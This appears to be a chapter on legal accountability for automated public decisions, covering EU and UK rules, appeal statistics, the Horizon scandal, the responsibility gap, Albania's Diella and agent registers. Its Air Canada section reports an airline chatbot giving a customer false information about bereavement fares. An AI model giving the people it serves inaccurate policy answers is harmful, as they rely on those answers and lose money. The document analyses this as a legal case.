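The city can send a letter citing an income limit only if it applied that limit. If a learned model combined 23 factors into a score instead, the letter would give a false reason for the decision. A language model could still make that false reason persuasive, so the city should generate the reasons from the rule and the facts that produced the result. If the city can't write a truthful letter this way, it could use the score to choose which applications staff read first, and have staff decide each application under the written rule.

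### Automated decisions in EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records and the biometric data used in face matching.

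A city will mostly need the second exception, a law that authorises the decision, because consent is rarely freely given when the authority is the only place to get a permit. If a fine counts as punishment for a criminal offence, a separate directive on police data, with its own limits on automated decisions, may apply instead.

In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice largely prevented authorities and companies from avoiding Article 22 by having one organisation calculate a score and another make the decision. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the customer would have had no effective protection, because the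 bank didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

The case was about private contracts, but its reasoning seems to apply to a city that buys risk scores. If caseworkers refuse nearly everyone below a certain score, the city can't safely assume that their sign-off takes these decisions outside Article 22.

In February 2025 the court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that this means a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that telling the person how different data would have changed the result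 might be sufficient. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

Under European law, a letter full of formulas is not an adequate explanation, but a counterfactual may be. For Dorina's rent supplement, even a counterfactual that satisfied the court might not reveal the mistake about her brother. A city would do well to send the actual figures and their source, whatever the legal minimum turns out to be.

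The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed on 19 November 2025, would rewrite Article 22, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The article would list the situations in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions would remain, but a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed a first compromise among the member states because it dropped what EDRi saw as several of the package's most dangerous changes to privacy law, but still called for rejecting the whole package. In late May 2026, the member states were discussing another revision, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission's change would matter more to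 banks and phone companies than to cities, since a city that fines traders or stops benefits would still need a law authorising it to automate the decision.

### What the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Its rules vary widely between the jobs a city might automate.

| Job | Treatment in the AI Act |
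|---|---|
| Helping a court research the facts and law, or apply the law to a case | High-risk |
| Similar work in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration | High-risk |
| Deciding whether someone gets, keeps or must repay essential public benefits | High-risk |
| Identifying people at a distance by their faces | High-risk where the law allows it at all |
| Confirming that someone is who they claim to be | Excluded from the high-risk biometric category |

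Some narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt, so the duties probably would not apply to software that only sorts incoming files. It is also unclear whether a city office that hears objections to the city's own fines counts as a court or a form of alternative dispute resolution. Nothing on the list clearly covers a camera used to detect stalls trading after hours.

The exclusion for identity checks makes sense if the main fear is mass surveillance. It is harder to justify when someone can't claim a benefit because the software never recognises her face. The GDPR may be her best protection, if an automated refusal affects her seriously enough.

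The Act also gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Such an explanation is closer to Dorina's second letter than a description of the model would be, but the right applies only to high-risk systems. The EU has postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (those that aren't part of a regulated product such as a lift) from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the member states' representatives confirmed the deal on 13 May 2026. A city can already demand the same testing and records in its contracts.

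### The British rules

Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D replaced it. Article 22A treats a decision as automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. Article 22B keeps the old restrictions mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. Organisations can otherwise automate significant decisions if they have a lawful basis for using the data and provide the safeguards in Article 22C. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers add detail by regulation, including on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

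For example, a city in the EU that wants to automate refusals of parking permits needs a law that authorises the automated decision. In Britain, a city's ordinary legal power to run the permit scheme may be enough, and a resident's protections apply almost entirely after the refusal.

This makes the safeguards very important, but the articles leave much of their content open. They require "information" about the decision but don't explicitly require reasons a resident could answer, and they set no deadline for the human review. A council could meet the wording with a standard paragraph and a contact form, although other parts of administrative law might require more. Face verification is an important exception to the relaxed rules because it normally uses biometric data to identify someone. A city that wants software alone to refuse accounts after a failed face match should expect the stricter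 test to apply.

### Few appeals, many errors

A low appeal rate can hide many wrong decisions, though cities sometimes treat it as a sign that their decisions are good. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and 1,000 are wrong. If 5% of the people affected by those errors appeal and all 50 succeed, 950 errors remain.

A comparison of two invented cities shows how misleading appeal figures can be.

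| | Eastport | Westport |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of the people affected who appeal | 5% | 60% |
| Errors corrected if every such appeal succeeds | 50 | 60 |
| Errors that remain | 950 | 40 |

Westport makes a tenth as many mistakes but has more successful appeals, because it explains its decisions clearly and makes objecting easy. A newspaper that counted successful appeals would therefore make it look slightly worse.

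The success rate of appeals doesn't reliably show whether a system is fair either, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. In Mathews v. Eldridge, one side quoted a reversal rate of 58.6% for appealed decisions, and the other quoted an overall rate of 3.3% for the same benefits system. The US Supreme Court concluded that such statistics rarely measure fairness well.

Decisions that nobody appeals can contain many errors. When Michigan's unemployment agency rechecked the fraud findings that people hadn't appealed, it reversed about 70% of them. People may have missed a notice in an online account they no longer used, or thought they couldn't win against a computer. The people most likely to give up are often those with the least time, money or knowledge of the language, so appeals also correct errors unevenly.

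To find out how often a system is wrong, a city has to recheck a random sample of its decisions. If officials recheck 200 of Eastport's decisions, they can expect to find about 20 errors, which would put the true error rate between about 7% and 15%. That estimate is rough, but far better than one based on appeals.

Appeals help a city find out what is going wrong, because residents bring evidence that it doesn't have. But appeals can miss rare faults. If a fault affects ten people and each has a 5% chance of appealing, there is about a 60% chance that nobody will. If it affects 1,000 people, about 50 will appeal, but their cases may be split among 20 officials who each see only two or three. The city needs to record why each appeal succeeded and look for reasons that recur. Otherwise the program can keep making the same mistake, as Robodebt did.

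### Horizon and the computer that was presumed right

An appeal can't correct much if the person who hears it assumes that the computer is right. The British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon in its branches, most of which were run by independent subpostmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted. According to the Law Gazette, more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, which turned out to be faulty. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in 2010.

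English law had made these convictions easier. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its output. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section, a change the Post Office wanted. The commission worried that sound prosecutions might fail on a technicality, and it accepted the argument that most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from incorrect data entry. After the repeal took effect in 2000, courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises the presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

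A subpostmaster could rarely show that the Post Office's Horizon software was at fault, because the evidence was in error logs and software records that the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled. In the branch, the subpostmaster saw only a shortfall, which theft could also have caused. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could make accounts show shortfalls that didn't exist. By early 2024 appeal courts had overturned only about 100 of the convictions, partly because many victims hadn't come forward. Parliament later quashed most of the rest by statute.

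Reform of the presumption has been slow. The government asked for evidence in January 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Under her amendment, courts could have accepted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the judge was satisfied it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot, a longstanding campaigner for the subpostmasters, noted that France, Germany and India already place stricter conditions on computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function.

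The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) record concern about "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer worked. The committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. The drafts were narrower than Chakrabarti's proposal because they aimed to make prosecutors comply with existing hearsay law. That law already requires proof that information supplied by a person was accurate if a computer's output depends on it. The committee's next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, did not change the hearsay rules.

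An American proposal has also stalled. It would require machine-generated evidence to meet the reliability standards for expert witnesses when no expert presents it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules revised the proposal in May and decided to study it further, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026).

The rule committee's concern is reasonable, because modern trials include many phone records, emails and camera footage that nobody disputes. Chakrabarti's amendment largely met it by allowing unchallenged evidence. In the same debate, according to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron raised the harder problem of how someone can challenge evidence without access to the system.

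A city can address this in its own procedures without a change in the law. It can send Dorina the original photograph, the time on the camera's clock, the date of its last check and a list of known faults. If she gives a plausible reason to doubt the finding, the city should have to prove it. She shouldn't need to identify the bug, since she can't see the code and the city can ask its supplier.

### What fuller procedure costs

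Procedural protections cost money that a city could spend elsewhere. In Mathews v. Eldridge, the majority pointed out that the cost of protecting people who are probably not entitled to a benefit may reduce what is left for those who are. Hearings also take time, so if every permit refusal led to one, applicants with good cases would wait longer.

Appeals may soon become much more common, because an AI agent can write an objection in a minute. Suppose a city issues 10,000 fines of 150 euros a year and spends 30 euros deciding each objection. If 5% of people object, the city spends 15,000 euros. If half object, it spends 150,000 euros, a tenth of the fines' total value. This is a real burden, but a city that can afford its fines only because people don't contest them has left part of the cost out of its budget, and it would have a reason to make objecting difficult.

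Many of the most useful protections are cheap. Sending digital evidence with the decision costs almost nothing, and it may prevent objections from people who can see that the city is right. A city can also suspend the payment deadline while an objection is open, and extend the deadline for objecting by as long as the person was locked out of their account. It can reserve full hearings for cases where a person's home, income or livelihood is at risk, or where someone has to decide whom to believe.

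A successful appeal can also be worth much more than one refund. Suppose Dorina wins because the photograph shows her packing up. The city could then spend 2,000 euros rechecking every fine its cameras issued in the half hour after closing time. If it finds 300 more traders who were packing up, it can return 45,000 euros to people who never objected.

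## Who answers when a joined platform goes wrong

Someone at the city has to order that recheck, pay for it and tell the traders what happened. On a joined platform it can be unclear who that is, because the market department chose the rule, the IT department runs the system, one company supplied the camera software, and another trained the image model inside it.

Accountability is a duty to explain what happened, to bear consequences for it and to repair the harm. It is different from causing the harm: Dorina's brother helped cause her fine by standing at the counter, but he owes nobody an explanation. Accountability is also different from legal liability, which is what a court can make someone pay. An insurer may be liable for a loss it did nothing to cause, and the city should tell Dorina why it fined her even if no court would award her damages.

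### Five parties to one fine

Suppose an inspector had approved Dorina's fine with one click. At least five parties could have prevented it.

| Party | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| City council | Traders need time to pack up | The bylaw's definition of "trading" |
| Market department | How often the cameras flag closed stalls | The evidence it requires before a fine |
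| Inspector | Nobody in the photograph is buying anything | This fine |
| Camera supplier | The software relies on lamps and people at counters | The training data, or the warning to customers |
| Developer of the image model | Such models can confuse a setting with an activity | The published tests and limits |

The department had the best chance of spotting the problem. It could have asked the council what "trading" meant, demanded the supplier's test results and run the cameras for a month without sending fines. It should therefore answer to Dorina for the whole fine and settle separately with the supplier.

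The inspector is the easiest person to blame, because her name is on the approval. But if she had 72 seconds for each case, she had little control over the result. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

Courts are beginning to test how far suppliers and developers are also responsible. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 US ruling that allowed a claim that Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employer's agent. They also report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Neither case would help Dorina recover her 150 euros. The developer of a general image model may not know that a city uses it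 to fine traders.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn create a "responsibility gap". The argument runs roughly like this.

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they could foresee it and had control over what caused it.
2. A learned model's behaviour comes from data, so nobody can foresee or control each of its outputs.
3. The model can't be responsible either, because it can't answer for what it does or make amends.
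4. So a learned model can cause harms for which nobody is responsible.

The second premise is true of individual outputs. A careful engineer could not have predicted that this stall, on this Friday, would cause the software to make an error.

The usual reply is that whoever deploys the system remains answerable, because they chose to deploy it. A city that runs a million checks with a 1% false positive rate can foresee about 10,000 false accusations, even if it can't foresee whose they will be. It can also choose not to run the checks, or to require better evidence before fining anyone. Blycha and colleagues make a similar point about negligence law, which asks whether someone could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. On this view, an AI agent's unpredictability is part of the risk its owner accepted, and cities already answer for their employees, who are unpredictable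 too.

I find no gap here as far as repair is concerned, since the city can refund Dorina without anyone having foreseen her case.

If the supplier keeps its model secret, the city can pay her back but can't tell her why the software classified her as trading. The reply also depends on somebody being able to identify the deployer, which is easy for a camera on a city lamp post but harder when agents from several organisations act together.

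### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the reduced fare.

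In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and saw no reason for customers to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

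Air Canada had not told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the tribunal decided the case without knowing. It asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's information accurate, not whether anyone could have predicted that particular answer. This supports the reply to the responsibility gap, though only for one small claim between a company and its customer. The claim depended on negligence, so a company that had tested its chatbot carefully might have had a better defence.

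The case also shows that the three duties can be met separately. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. This was a limited explanation, but Moffatt waited another year for the tribunal to order repair.

### A tax letter that wasn't a decision

Governments can be harder to hold to the text their computers generate. In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to waive the interest. An official typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter said the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including interest. The official hadn't read it before it went out. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

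The tax office later said it had never decided to waive the interest, and in 2016 it waived only a very small part. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court of Australia judges agreed with the office. They accepted that the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would settle everything, but held that a decision to waive the interest required both a conclusion and an outward act, such as sending a letter. The official had sent the letter without reaching a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision. They conceded that this might seem unfair, but thought such cases would be rare.

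Justice Kerr, who dissented, doubted that. He wrote that software already made decisions without any human mental process, and that the legal idea of a decision had to take account of this. In his view, an agency shouldn't be able to disown a letter that looks like a decision by pointing to what its official had privately intended. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

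In Pintarich, a letter went out in the tax office's name, but nobody had decided what it said. The technology was an ordinary template, and the official could have read the letter, so the apparent responsibility gap came from the legal definition of a decision. *Deliberation and automation*, an article about the case, argues for a more flexible definition.

The majority accepted that its definition might not suit every legal question. The court did not consider contract or estoppel (a rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement others have relied on) because Pintarich raised them too late. Some Australian laws already avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the agency's.

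A city should adopt a similar rule before it lets software send approvals. Otherwise Dorina could buy a new cart because the app had extended her permit, then learn that no official had decided to extend it.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albanian prime minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a minister and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". Diella had started as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services.

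The legal documents don't suggest that Diella, Albania's "AI minister", holds public office. The president's decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting it up and running it, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. DW found no evidence at the time that Diella made real decisions, and the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision.

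More than a year later, Diella still doesn't award contracts. On 17 November 2026 the public broadcaster RTSH published Kalemi's (2026) report *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* ("Minister Diella presents the new model of centralised procurement"). In his speech on the model, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic system. Under the plan described in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Diella would assemble a virtual file on each business from more than 40 public registers and oversee work such as drafting technical specifications and evaluating bids. The agency, the government's own press office, adds that decision-making will remain human.

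That makes Diella decision support, at least on paper. A company that loses a tender will need to know who ranked the bids and whether the officials who signed the result had examined the bids. The government promised that Diella's decisions would be auditable but had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

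IntelliNews also reports that prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders, and have charged its director and deputy director. They had not indicted anyone by August 2026, and the tenders in question did not include Diella's own development. Whatever the outcome, the people who build and configure a procurement system can influence its results, so they need supervision even if the software is called incorruptible.

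Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, has gone to court, saying they were used without her permission. The government denies this. She named the Council of Ministers, the agency, a private company and Rama as defendants, DW reports, but not Diella, which has no money and can't appear in court.

### When one mistake causes the next

A joined platform makes it harder to work out who should answer for an error, because one department's output becomes another's input. Suppose a case goes through four steps, each right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, all four are right in about 96% of cases (0.99⁴).

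Real errors are often linked. Suppose the population register mixes up Dorina's record with that of another woman of the same name. The platform sends Dorina the other woman's fine. When she tries to object, the identity check rejects her because her face doesn't match the other woman's photograph. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call a failure that spreads through a system like this a "cross-layer cascade".

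The overall error rate can hide such links. Suppose a city of 100,000 residents wrongly fines 1% of them and wrongly locks out 1%.

| | Independent errors | Linked errors |
|---|---|---|
| Residents wrongly fined | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Residents wrongly locked out | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Residents with both problems | 10 | 500 |
| Residents with at least one problem | 1,990 | 1,500 |

On the platform with linked errors, 500 people instead of 10 have a wrongful fine they can't log in to contest. Fewer people have a problem overall, though, so that platform looks better in a report that counts affected residents. A city should therefore count combinations of errors, starting with those that block an objection.

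Each department may have a truthful answer for Dorina. The market department received no objection, the identity team's software correctly found that two faces differed, and the register office had no report of a mistake. But none of them has to fix the whole problem. The city needs one office that is responsible for a disputed case from beginning to end and can give orders to the others. That office should be able to suspend everything that depends on the disputed record and accept Dorina's objection without requiring her to log in.

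It also has to correct the mistake in other systems. If the unpaid fine raised Dorina's risk score or blocked her permit renewal, cancelling the fine fixes only part of the problem. The platform should record where it sends each finding so that it can send any correction to the same places.

### Detecting, judging and hearing appeals

Governments often separate the people who look for violations from those who rule on them, and both from those who hear appeals. Someone who has spent a month building a case may find it hard to see its weaknesses, and few people readily admit their own mistakes. American federal law, for example, generally bars officials who investigated or prosecuted a case from helping to decide it after a formal hearing. But in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that a board doesn't violate due process merely because it both investigates and judges.

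Software can undo this separation without changing the organisation chart. The inspector and the appeals officer may work in different buildings but read the same model-generated summary. If that summary wrongly describes Dorina as "serving a customer", both start from that mistake.

Buying from two suppliers doesn't guarantee independent decisions, because both products may use the same model or have been trained on the same data. One supplier can provide the database for all three jobs without much danger if it only stores the files and people judge the original evidence. The city can test whether the appeals software is independent by giving it cases the detection software got wrong. If the appeals software misses most of these errors but catches others, it is repeating the detection software's mistakes.

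Every successful appeal is evidence that the detection product failed, so the company that sells the cameras has a financial interest in seeing objections rejected. It shouldn't also sell the software that assesses them. The appeals office should control its own settings, and the detection team shouldn't be able to edit the office's files.

### Logs, registers and audits

The city can only explain a decision if it has kept a record of it. In Pintarich's case, there was no evidence of which templates the official had chosen or what text they contained. Moffatt could show the tribunal a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but residents shouldn't have to save every answer in case it turns out to be wrong.

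Darapaneni and colleagues propose an auditable chain from the source data to the action and its effects, with an entry each time one AI agent hands work to another. For Dorina's fine, this would include the original photograph, the model and rule versions, the score, the inspector's name and how long the inspector had the file open. Logs help only if the people who need them can read them, and the subpostmasters couldn't read Horizon's. Detailed logs also record a lot about residents' lives, so the city should limit access to them and delete them once the deadline for challenges has passed.

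Public algorithm registers are less useful to someone who has been fined. Councillors and journalists can learn from them that a system exists and what it is for, but a register can also still contain claims that a trial failed to support, as Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check did. A register should include results from live use and the date of the last check, because without them it can end up promoting the systems it lists.

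Independent audits have a much better record of finding problems, including those with HMRC's travel data, Chicago's gunshot alerts and Australia's benefit cancellations. The auditors in these cases didn't depend on the supplier for their fees, and they could examine government records. But most of these audits came after people had lost money, so an audit doesn't replace testing before launch.

### Contracts, suspension and compensation

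The contract determines whether a city can get the information it needs from a supplier. Houston's school district couldn't when teachers challenged their scores. A city can require the supplier to rerun individual cases, report known faults within days, give notice of updates and help pay for rechecks. It should also avoid paying the supplier for each fine issued. These terms let the city recover costs from the supplier, but a resident shouldn't have to wait while the city and supplier argue.

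Someone also needs the power to stop the system. Delays in shutting down Australia's automated benefit cancellations and the English motorway cameras prolonged the harm they caused. A city can name an official in advance and set a trigger for a shutdown, such as three successful appeals with the same cause in a month. It also has to keep enough staff and paper forms to work without the software, because an official who has no alternative will hesitate to switch it off.

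Compensation should cover more than the refund. Dorina may have lost a morning's trade, and Pintarich's bank had lent money based on a letter that the tax office disowned. Small fixed payments would avoid arguments about the value of each person's time. Adding 20 euros to each of the 300 refunds in the earlier example would cost the city 6,000 euros. The department that ran the system should pay this from its own budget, which would give it a reason to find faults early.

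Large claims can take much longer. Australia agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million to Robodebt's victims, about six years after courts and lawyers forced the government to abandon income averaging. The EU's new product liability rules apply to products sold from December 2026. They cover software, but only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't compensate Dorina for a wrongful fine.

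### A register for AI agents

AI agents add the problem of finding out who is behind an action. Existing technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system. According to Blycha and colleagues, they can't establish who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that permission was legally valid. The group calls this the "legal attribution gap".

The proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture would register each AI system and link it to at least one identified legal person. Each system would also carry machine-readable legal terms, tied to it by cryptography, which software would check each time the system acted. Those terms could include the law in force at that moment. Anyone with the authority to do so could revoke the system's permission to act.

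For example, a city might register the agent that sends its market fines in the market department's name. Before each fine, the software would check that the bylaw was still in force and that the department had authorised fines of this size. If the council had repealed the bylaw that morning, the agent would stop. A check like this might have caught Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations, if someone had updated the legal terms correctly.

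That condition is hard to meet, because turning a law into machine-readable terms raises the old difficulties with words like "reasonable". The check also wouldn't reveal that Dorina was packing up. Blycha and colleagues list drafting and participants outside the system among its limits, and testing it in practice as an open question.

They argue that an economy can't include both people and autonomous machines without this kind of infrastructure. Moffatt's case suggests that this is too strong, since nobody needed a register to work out whose chatbot was on Air Canada's website. A register would be more useful when Dorina's agent places an order with a wholesaler's agent, which passes it to a third company's agent, and the city receives a permit application that none of the three companies admits sending. Until such a system exists, the city can refuse applications from agents that don't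 identify a person or organisation who will answer for them.
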